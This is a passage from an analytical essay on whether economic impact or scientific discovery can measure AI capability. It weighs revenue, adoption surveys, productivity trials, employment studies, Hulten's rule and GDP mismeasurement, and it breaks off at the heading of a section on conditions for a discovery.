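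Nadella expects use to grow faster than prices fall. This effect is known as Jevons' paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines increased the total demand for coal. Nadella's example is that Microsoft sold few copies of its database software in India, but cloud computing, which people could rent in small amounts, became a far bigger business there. In the table above, use would have to grow tenfold to keep revenue level. Patel doubted that demand works this way for people like him, because AI was already very cheap for him and he mainly wanted it to be smarter. A price cut could therefore raise or lower revenue, depending on which of them is right about most customers, without any change in the model's ability.

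A developer that gives a model away earns no revenue from it. Some of the benefit may still appear in GDP, for instance if builders use the model to prepare quotes and have time for more jobs. But if a million people each save two hours a week and spend the time with their children, GDP doesn't change. A free model could even reduce GDP by taking customers from a paid competitor.

Competition also makes revenue a poor guide to differences between models. Epoch AI notes that in a market where the winner takes nearly everything, even a small lead in capability could let one group of developers capture most of the value. It also hopes that a point on its Capabilities Index might one day translate into revenue. But in a price war, the revenue per point could collapse within weeks while the index stayed the same.

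### How hard it is to fake an effect

The third premise holds for Nadella's criterion, because nobody can raise world growth to 10% without making something useful to an enormous number of people, whereas a developer can raise a coding score by training a model on bug fixes. The premise is less convincing for smaller totals. A company can increase its revenue by investing in a customer that spends the money on the company's models, or increase this year's profit by postponing research. Under the Microsoft contract, OpenAI stood to gain from a finding that it had achieved AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, so both had a reason to argue over what "the ability to generate" profits meant.

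Growth is hard to fake because so many things affect it, but this also makes it hard to tell how much of it comes from AI. Suppose growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year for unrelated reasons, and AI adds 0.3 points. Even if economists knew exactly what average growth would have been without AI, they would need about 87 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If AI raised growth from 3% to 10%, one year would be enough. Nadella's benchmark would therefore make a complete transformation of the economy obvious, but it would be of little use for measuring smaller effects. It also gives one number for all AI combined, so it can't replace benchmarks for comparing models.

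### The same model in two countries

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Suppose two similar countries both grow by 2% a year. A company releases a model in the first country, and growth there rises to 3%. The second country bans the model. The model's impact is about one percentage point of growth in the first country and zero in the second, although its abilities are the same in both.

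A defender of the measure could reply that the ban makes it more accurate, because economists can use the second country's growth to estimate how the first would have grown without the model. This does make them more confident that the model caused the extra growth, but they have still only measured what the model does under one country's laws and prices. If the second country lifts the ban next year, the model's total impact may double without any improvement in the model.

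In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an AI medical researcher. Whether it can outperform a human on its own depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't and won't do. They conclude that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter describes the state of the world instead of a property of an AI system, and that trying to test it in a laboratory would be "a category error". This goes a little too far, because we can reasonably ask how well a newly trained surgeon would operate before she has a licence, and we can ask the same about an AI researcher. But Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can build a convincing enough imitation of a real workplace to find out, and the difficulties with paid-work tests support that doubt.

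Another problem with the charter's definition is that the value of work changes once AI can do it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the price of an automated task falls and people move to other work. Suppose AI outperforms people at tasks worth $60 of every $100 in the economy, which meets the definition. Competition then cuts the price of those tasks by 80%, to $12, while the rest stays at $40. The AI now outperforms people at only 23% of the work by value, so it no longer meets the definition, even though it hasn't got worse. We could avoid this by using the jobs and prices of a fixed year, but that would be a benchmark again, and it would slowly become outdated.

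### Diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to impact as a measure is that diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, is limited by how quickly people and institutions can change. They distinguish diffusion from invention and innovation. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, illustrates the distinction with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and diffusion happens when most law firms adopt the tool. Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* emphasise the gap between invention and innovation, since evaluating a model doesn't tell us whether the products built on it are useful.

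The later steps take longer because companies have to train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to settle the rules. Factory owners gained fairly little from electricity when they only swapped a steam engine for one big electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades. Nadella, who proposed the growth benchmark, describes a similar change in offices. Before personal computers, a multinational company made its forecasts by fax and internal memo, and the result might arrive just in time for the next quarter. Spreadsheets and email made this much faster, but only after people changed the whole procedure. He expects the same slow work with AI, so he expects growth to arrive well after the technology. He thinks the law may be the biggest constraint, because no society will accept "AI did that" as an excuse and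 some human has to be liable.

Suppose a model could do 50% of a country's office work. The law permits AI to do 80% of that, usable products exist for half of what remains, and a fifth of companies have reorganised enough to use them:

50% × 80% × 50% × 20% = 4%

AI therefore does 4% of the office work. A model that could do only 25% of it would have the same impact in a country where two-fifths of companies had reorganised. We couldn't tell from the 4% alone which country had the better model. We would need to know the other factors, and companies and governments can change all of them without changing the model.

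Growth can stay low even after AI has spread widely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the weakest sectors hold back the rest, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose AI makes half of the economy's work ten times as productive and doesn't affect the other half, and people want the two kinds of output in the same proportions as before. Producing the old level of output then takes 55% as much work, so total output can rise by about 80%. Spread over 20 years, that adds about 3 percentage points to annual growth. This would be one of the largest economic changes in history, but added to ordinary growth of 2% or 3%, it would probably fall short of Nadella's 10%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, annual growth averaged below 3% even during the Industrial Revolution.

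### Faster diffusion

Several writers think that AI will spread much faster than electricity did. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in them. Alexander starts from that figure and shortens it because AI has spread faster than personal computers did in nearly every way.

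His main reason to expect a still shorter gap is that AI can help with its own adoption. A company that wanted computers had to hire technicians and security experts and buy specialist software, but a sufficiently capable AI could do that work and train the staff. Regulation is his main reason to expect a longer gap. He doesn't think it would delay AI everywhere, since some jobs need no government approval, and success in those jobs would be evidence that AI is safe in others.

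Alexander also gives even odds that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in most fields within four years of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His median date for AI being able to do those jobs is 2034. If all his median estimates came true, AI would surpass the top geniuses in most fields in 2038 but wouldn't do half of knowledge work until 2044. So even if AI is adopted fairly quickly, someone who judged it by its effect on jobs could recognize its abilities several years late, when an accurate measure would matter most.

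Other critics dispute what slow diffusion means. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the impact may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, expects capabilities, diffusion or both to grow exponentially. If he is right, a small impact this year is a poor predictor of the impact a few years later, which is another reason not to treat current impact as a measure of what AI can do.

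### What a long absence of impact would show

Patel (2025) gives the most direct reply to the diffusion objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He calls slow diffusion a "cope", an excuse for models that lack the abilities needed to be valuable across the economy. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that real AGI could join an economy immediately, as skilled, enterprising immigrants do. Patel thinks this would be even easier for AI, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and employers could copy a good AI worker, whereas hiring a person is always risky. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he thinks companies would spend trillions on AI that could truly replace them.

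Patel illustrates the missing ability with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answers that her job contains many such small tasks, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and that it isn't worth training a model for each one, whereas a person learns them on the job. Patel (2025) had already argued in June that large companies were held back by the difficulty of getting humanlike work out of language models, not by stodgy managers.

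The comparison with immigrants supports Patel less than it seems to. People also face barriers unrelated to ability. Even a highly skilled surgeon may need years to get a licence after moving to another country. When an immigrant starts work, the company already has contracts, managers and insurance designed for human employees. But many office jobs need no licence, and Patel is right that companies fill them all the time.

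Suppose we initially think a model is equally likely to be able or unable to do most knowledge work, and that a model that can't will never take over half of it. If several years pass and AI still doesn't do half of knowledge work, how much we should lower our opinion of the model depends on how quickly we expected a capable one to spread. The first and last rows use invented figures, and the middle row uses Alexander's.

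| Expected diffusion | Chance that a capable model has the impact within 3 years | Probability that it is capable, after 3 years without impact | Chance within 10 years | Probability after 10 years without impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 9% | 99% | 1% |
| Alexander | 25% | 43% | 50% | 33% |
| Slow | 5% | 49% | 20% | 44% |

If a model has had no economic impact after three years, someone who expects fast diffusion should be nearly certain that it wasn't capable, while someone who expects slow diffusion has learned almost nothing. So a lack of impact can't settle Patel's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, because its weight as evidence depends on how fast AI diffuses, which they dispute.

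The calculation also assumes that one model stays the best for years. But developers release better ones every few months, so the current best has had little time to affect anything. If AI hasn't transformed offices in the three years since a model came out, that is some evidence about that model, but very little about one released last month.

We can learn more from people who can adopt AI easily, such as freelancers and small companies that need nobody's permission. If they try a model on a task and stop using it, the model probably isn't good enough at that task. Even this evidence doesn't always show whether capability or diffusion explains how much value AI provides. Patel treats coding as the one field where AI already provides a lot of value, and he would say this is because models are better at it. But programmers also adopt new tools readily and can test AI-written code automatically,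 so diffusion should be fastest there too.

Radiology shows that adoption can be quick without making the profession redundant. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has hired 55% more radiologists since 2016. The clinic has adopted AI enthusiastically, so slow adoption can't explain the hiring. More likely, radiologists do more than read scans, or cheaper readings lead doctors to order more scans. If radiologists do more than read scans, that would mean the models lack some of the abilities the job requires. But demand for more scans could keep radiologists employed even if models read every scan perfectly, because a person would still have to deal with the results.

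The journalist Derek Thompson thinks the ordinary economic figures of mid-2026 are good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. He also quotes François Chollet, who says there is "still zero job from 2022" that AI can do from start to finish, because it can't work without supervision. Chollet's explanation is about AI's ability, so it supports Patel's view at least as much as Narayanan and Kapoor's.

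Patel's argument is stronger when he uses low revenue to correct assumptions about what a job requires. He says if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. It didn't, and he concludes that his idea of general intelligence was too narrow. Benchmark makers can't test for an ability they haven't realised is necessary, but customers will notice the lack of it. Someone still has to identify the missing ability, because revenue figures don't show what it is.

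A large and lasting economic impact is much better evidence about an AI's capability than the absence of one. If thousands of companies keep paying for an AI accountant after their own staff have checked its work, it can almost certainly do a good deal of accounting. That would give us a lower bound on its ability, but we would still have to test it to estimate the most it can do.

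## What economic data show about AI so far

Economic data on AI differ most in how quickly they respond to a new model. An AI company's revenue can change within weeks of a release. Adoption surveys take longer to show an effect, studies of productivity and employment take longer still, and national accounts may take a decade.

### Revenue

AI companies and the press usually quote a run rate, or annualised revenue, which often means one month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number*, an Epoch AI newsletter, that Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion. Its revenue for the whole year was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

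The prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public is better evidence than a run rate because companies are legally liable for false statements in such documents. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the figures from an updated version. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%.

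The evidence on OpenAI is weaker, since most of it comes from unnamed people describing what the company has told investors. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) cited such people in reporting that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to one unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. If the $50 billion is twelve times September's revenue, OpenAI took in about $4.2 billion that month, but averaged only $2.9 billion a month in July and August. Such a jump is possible, but OpenAI may calculate its run rate differently.

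A source told Reuters that the $20 billion correction came mainly from an attempt to count OpenAI's revenue the way Anthropic counts its own (*OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication*, The Irish Times, 2026). Many customers buy AI models through cloud companies such as Amazon. Anthropic counts everything these customers pay as revenue and treats the cloud company's share, about 16%, as a cost. You and Bye write that OpenAI counts only the part it receives, while Reuters writes that OpenAI leaves these sales out.

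This difference could change which company appears larger. About half of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies last year. If that was still true in the third quarter, subtracting the cloud companies' share would lower its revenue from $17 billion to $15.6 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion. Leaving out all cloud sales would lower it to $8.5 billion, less than OpenAI's.

You and Bye argue for treating revenue as AI's most important number. By August 2026, customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic almost $10 billion a month, which is evidence that their models are useful. The two companies' combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion. Technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year. You and Bye point out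 that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but the calculation implies that either growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the economy.

The 3.5 may be somewhat too high. The $105 billion includes $40 billion for OpenAI, and Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* relays a Financial Times report that the $40 billion also came from an attempt to match Anthropic's method. If the figure for the start of the year used OpenAI's narrower method, part of the growth comes from the change in accounting.

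You and Bye also acknowledge that revenue would keep growing for a while if models stopped improving, because more people would start using the existing ones. Revenue growth therefore reflects wider adoption as well as better models. Falling prices make revenue even harder to interpret. The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI research in the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*. If customers had kept buying the same amount at the same level of performance, their spending would have fallen by 92% in a year. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, its revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47% with the same models.

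Revenue can also come from selling below cost. OpenAI lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, though much of that money presumably went into developing future models. A few buyers can also have a large influence on revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. If one of them switched to a competitor for a better price, Anthropic's revenue would fall noticeably even though its models were just as good.

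### Adoption

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business receives it once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied based on the Census data.

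This series can't be extended back before November 2025 because the survey question changed then. According to a Federal Reserve (2026) note, the survey previously asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and now asks about "any of its business functions". A bakery that uses a chatbot to write job advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. In September 2025, between 7% and 13% of businesses in each size group answered yes to the old question, so a chart combining answers to both questions would show a surge in adoption that didn't happen.

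The rate also depends on whether we count businesses or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32% when it weighted firms by their number of employees. The weighted rate is higher because large firms use AI more. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it. Even the weighted rate isn't the share of workers who use AI, because it counts all of a firm's employees even if only one department uses it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a separate survey of individuals, in which about 41% said in late 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some of them probably use it without their employer's knowledge.

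Other sources give much higher rates for businesses. More than half of the companies that use Ramp, a corporate card provider, paid for AI in September 2026, according to billing records cited in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Since many people use free versions, we would expect this rate to be lower than the Census Bureau's figure for AI use. It is higher, so Ramp's customers are probably far from typical. Goldman Sachs surveyed small businesses that had taken part in its own training programme and found that 86% used AI. Only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

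The main flaw of adoption rates is that they count a business that used a chatbot once the same as one that rebuilt its accounting department around AI. For *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey also asked companies whether AI had affected their earnings. The share reporting any effect was 37%, the same as a year earlier. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% over that year.

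The flat 37% could mean that AI agents aren't saving much money yet, but it could also stay flat if they were. If AI lets every insurer process claims for $10 less, and competition forces them all to cut their prices by $10, customers gain the full $10 and no insurer's earnings change. The question also groups tiny effects with enormous ones, and executives have to guess what their earnings would have been without AI.

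### Productivity

Randomised experiments avoid some of this guesswork. For its 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

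Some critics suggest that the programmers were still learning to use Cursor, the main AI programming tool in the trial. About three-quarters were new to it, and people often get slower before they get faster with a new tool. Becker takes this explanation seriously but doubts that it explains much of the slowdown. All the programmers had used language models before, their instructions to the AI seemed reasonable to him in the hours of recordings he watched, and they didn't seem to improve during the trial. One chart did show a speedup among those with the most Cursor experience. But METR had classified one programmer by a cautious estimate of 50 hours of use, while that person's own time-tracking software had recorded 140. Moving that person to the most experienced group would reduce the speedup to roughly zero, so the chart is weak evidence either way.

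METR repeated the experiment with newer models, starting in late 2025. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these results unreliable because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for four of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six, the true saving is 20%. If programmers hold back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving would be only about 7%. This kind of trial may therefore get less accurate as AI gets more useful.

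Studies of what programmers produce find much larger changes. He et al. (2026) found that pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared program, rose to 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

Why do the gains shrink? One reason is that writing code is only part of the work behind a release. People also have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. If coding makes up a share w of the time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

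1 / (1 − w + w / s)

A 180% increase makes s equal to 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work, the formula gives 1.30, which matches the 30% rise in releases. The two figures are therefore compatible, but this doesn't prove that the explanation is right, especially as 180% was the largest increase found. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56% until something else got faster too.

Some of the extra output may also be worth less. Programmers can raise the number of pull requests by dividing the same work into smaller pieces, and maintainers may accept a smaller share of them. If programmers submitted 209 changes instead of 100, but maintainers accepted half of them instead of 80%, the number accepted would rise by 31%. Such a drop in the acceptance rate is plausible, because METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass automatic tests.

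The final step, from a release to a product that people want, depends on users, who have limited time to try new programs. If developers release 30% more programs, each may get fewer downloads. Downloads can also miss real improvements, such as an update that makes a program safer for its existing users. But anyone who inferred AI's value to the public from the 180% figure would almost certainly overestimate it.

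### Employment

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of US payroll records by Stanford University economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

The 19% is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the comparison group rose from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89. Much of the gap could come from companies hiring fewer beginners.

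Other researchers have found little or no effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. It found no significant effect on either and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. The Budget Lab at Yale University (2025) found that the mix of occupations in the US wasn't changing much faster than it had when earlier technologies, such as the internet, were spreading. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of the small businesses using AI reported no effect on their workforce, 6% had cut jobs because of AI and 5% had added them.

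These results conflict less than they seem to. If young people in jobs highly exposed to AI make up 2% of all workers, a 19% shortfall in their employment would lower total employment by about 0.4%, which is easy to miss in data on the whole workforce. Denmark also has different companies and labour laws, and its data end earlier.

It is harder to show that AI caused the American gap. Programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI, but software companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly address this by comparing workers within the same company, since high interest rates should affect all its staff. But a company short of money may stop hiring junior programmers before it stops hiring junior cleaners, with or without AI.

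Even a proven effect on employment would be hard to interpret as a measure of capability because people may order more of the work that AI makes cheaper, as the example of radiologists suggests.

### Hulten's rule

Economists can estimate AI's effect on a whole economy before it appears in the national accounts. The usual method is Hulten's rule, named after the economist Charles Hulten:

productivity gain = share of the economy affected × cost saving

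For example, if companies spend $5 of every $100 in the economy on processing invoices, and AI cuts that cost by 20%, they save $1. The people and equipment this frees up can produce other things, so the economy can produce about 1% more with the same resources.

Daron Acemoglu used the rule in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of work tasks and assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of the economy. Experiments had found average savings in labour costs of about 27%. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so he put the overall saving at 14.4%:

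4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

This is the total gain over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. The forecast predates the wide use of coding agents, and its result is very sensitive to the two inputs.

| Assumption | Share affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Companies use AI for all the exposed tasks | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| The saving is also twice as large | 19.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% |

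Newer estimates are higher. The Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025), a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) also uses Hulten's rule and estimates that AI would add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth for a decade, raising productivity by nearly 20% in total. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. These estimates leave out the time people spend checking the results outside the conversation. A few months later, Anthropic accounted for tasks on which Claude fails and cut the estimate to roughly one point a year. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high number, and METR's first trial is a reason to distrust anyone's impression of time saved. But Acemoglu's inputs are out of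 date, so the true figure could well lie between his estimate and Anthropic's.

Hulten's rule is accurate only for small changes. In the earlier example of AI making half of the economy's work ten times as productive, the rule implies a gain of 50% × 90% = 45%, although output could rise by about 80%. The rule also counts only savings on things people already spend money on. A drug that nobody could make before has no earlier cost for AI to reduce, so the rule assigns no value to its discovery.

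### What GDP misses

National accounts will eventually show whether output grew faster, but they leave out some of what AI produces, including much of the benefit of free chatbots. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) estimated this benefit by asking Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. The average was about $98, which comes to roughly $97 billion a year for an estimated 82 million users. This figure is uncertain, because people may name a different sum when the choice is real, but the value is clearly above zero.

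Falling prices also make AI's economic output hard to measure. Conversable Economist (2026) describes research by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, who put spending on AI computing power at about $250 billion a year. GDP includes this spending, but each dollar buys more computing as chips improve. Statisticians normally adjust prices for such changes in quality, as they do for computers. To do this for AI services, they would have to know how much better this year's model is than last year's. They would need something like a benchmark to measure that, so economic data can't fully replace tests.

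The largest known gap in the American figures involves chips. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives an example in which Nvidia designs a chip in the US, pays foreign manufacturers $10,000 to make it, and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign company that builds servers. An American data centre then buys the finished product for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value in the US, which the official accounts should record as an export. They don't, because the chip wasn't shipped from the US and nobody paid Nvidia separately for the design.

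| | Correct accounts | Official accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on US GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia profits missing from US GDP have lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. The latest quarterly growth rate was 1.5%. The US statistics agency confirmed that it doesn't collect the data needed to record the sales behind these profits. Taiwan, where Nvidia's main manufacturer is based, correctly leaves the profits out of its own GDP, so they don't appear in any country's GDP. They do appear in gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes, but that measure has other errors and gets less attention. Because the missing amount is growing, it distorts GDP growth as well as the level of GDP. The effect could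 reach almost two percentage points of growth a year by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's profits keep rising at their recent pace.

A year earlier, economists at Goldman Sachs had calculated that spending on AI infrastructure had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of which the official figures left out (Fortune, 2025). They said this was because a chip counts towards GDP only when someone buys the final product that contains it. The two estimates cover much of the same money, so we shouldn't add them together.

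Both estimates are about building AI, not its effect on the people who use it. If companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips for models that later disappointed them, perfect accounts would still record the chips as output. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* argues that uncounted AI output could one day make up most economic activity. It compares the situation to the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Because some output goes uncounted, weak growth doesn't prove that AI does little, but this doesn't establish how much output is uncounted.

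### Comparing two models, or two decades

Suppose a developer releases two models a month apart and we want to know which is better. Of all these series, only revenue could respond in time, and only if we knew how much each model earned. Willison quotes Ramp's estimates of how its customers divided their spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026:

| Model | Share of spending |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0% |
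| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.5% |

Customers spent more on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5 in July, and more on Fable 5 than on Opus 5, the reverse of the models' order in tests of paid work. Opus 5 beat Fable 5 by a wide margin in Artificial Analysis' comparison, and Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 on the Remote Labor Index. Opus 5 was on sale for only the last eight days of July, but even if customers had spent on it at the same rate all month, its share would have been about 14%, half that of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was expensive, and many companies probably hadn't yet replaced a model that worked. Spending therefore reflects a mixture of quality, price and habit. It would be more informative after customers had tried the models for several months, but the developer would probably have released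 another one by then.

The Census survey measures AI use in general, so it couldn't compare the two models even if it ran more often. A randomised trial could, but if results varied as much as in METR's first trial, it would need nearly 7,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference in working time. Employment and GDP figures can't separate one model's effect from another's.

GDP is better suited to comparing whole decades, but only if AI's effect is large. If growth varies independently by about one percentage point from year to year, comparing one decade's average with the next gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 1.25 points a year. An effect as large as Anthropic's original estimate of 1.8 points would probably be detectable, but its revised estimate of about one point might not be. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% over ten years would be far too small to detect,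 since it is only about 0.07 points a year, less than a quarter of the yearly growth that the national accounts may already be missing because of Nvidia.

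## The argument for new discoveries as the measure

Pachocki's other proposed measure is whether AI discovers things nobody knew. A discovery doesn't have to spread through the economy before it counts. If a model proves an old conjecture, we know it can do so as soon as someone has checked the proof, whatever companies and regulators do next.

Supporters prefer new discoveries to test scores as a measure for three reasons. A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem nobody had solved. Discoveries have no maximum score, because harder problems remain however good models get. And discoveries are much of what people want advanced AI for, since a model that only repeats existing medical knowledge won't cure diseases that are now incurable.

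The point about memorisation is the strongest, but a model may still have memorised every step of a proof except the last, and a problem that looks unsolved may have an answer in a paper that few people have read. As a measure, discoveries lack a scale as well as a ceiling. On a benchmark, 70% is better than 60%, but there is no agreed way to decide whether a theorem about spheres is a greater achievement than a new enzyme. People also want different things from AI. A drug company may want discoveries, while an insurer wants its claims processed.

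### What supporters of the measure look for

In a 2026 interview (*OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, transcribed by The Transcript Desk), Pachocki said that mathematics had guided OpenAI's work on reasoning because its problems can be arbitrarily hard and still have a definite answer. He was now watching for models that could discover new things and carry out long research projects. He wanted to see an insight that would intrigue him if it came from someone on his own team, but so far the models had produced only minor but useful ideas.

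By September, Pachocki was writing that models were "starting to push the boundaries of science". He added that OpenAI could make them better at mathematical research but prioritized automating AI research. The number of theorems a company's models prove therefore depends partly on how much the company prioritizes mathematics.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI system can repeat a past discovery. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If the system succeeded, he would call it AGI. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test*, a blog post, traces the proposal to an interview in Bangalore in February 2026. Hassabis has also asked whether a system that plays Go like a world champion could have invented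 the game.

A physicist in 1911 had many of the ingredients of general relativity. Einstein had published special relativity and had noticed that gravity and acceleration feel the same inside a closed box. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Because examiners would have the answer in advance, which nobody does with a real discovery, they could easily recognise a theory that produced the right drift without adjustment, and they could repeat the test on other models.

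The test would be hard to run fairly. A scan of a 1905 textbook might include a preface from 1960, and a prompt that suggested thinking about curved space would give away much of the answer. Developers would also have far less text from before 1911 than they use to train current models, so a model might fail only because it had too little to learn from. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, so a model could fail and still be an excellent scientist.

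Since 2023 Dwarkesh Patel has asked AI researchers why models that had memorised so much of human knowledge had made hardly any discoveries by connecting it. He thinks that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much medicine would notice possible cures. People have made discoveries this way. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson saw that some papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, to thicker blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Nobody had connected the two findings. He suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support.

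One answer to Patel is that a model usually spends a few minutes on whatever its user asked. It doesn't compare thousands of pairs of medical papers unless someone tells it to and pays for the computing. His question was still a good reason for doubt when he first asked it, though the results of 2026 have largely answered it in mathematics.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, set a different standard in his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI Model*. He had been an excellent student and was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He argued that good students answer questions their teachers can already answer, whereas original scientists ask questions others haven't thought of and doubt things everyone believes. He regarded even very hard tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, as exams for good students. By Wolf's standard, a model that solves a famous open problem has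 done only part of the work, because a person chose the question.

### Five conditions for a discovery

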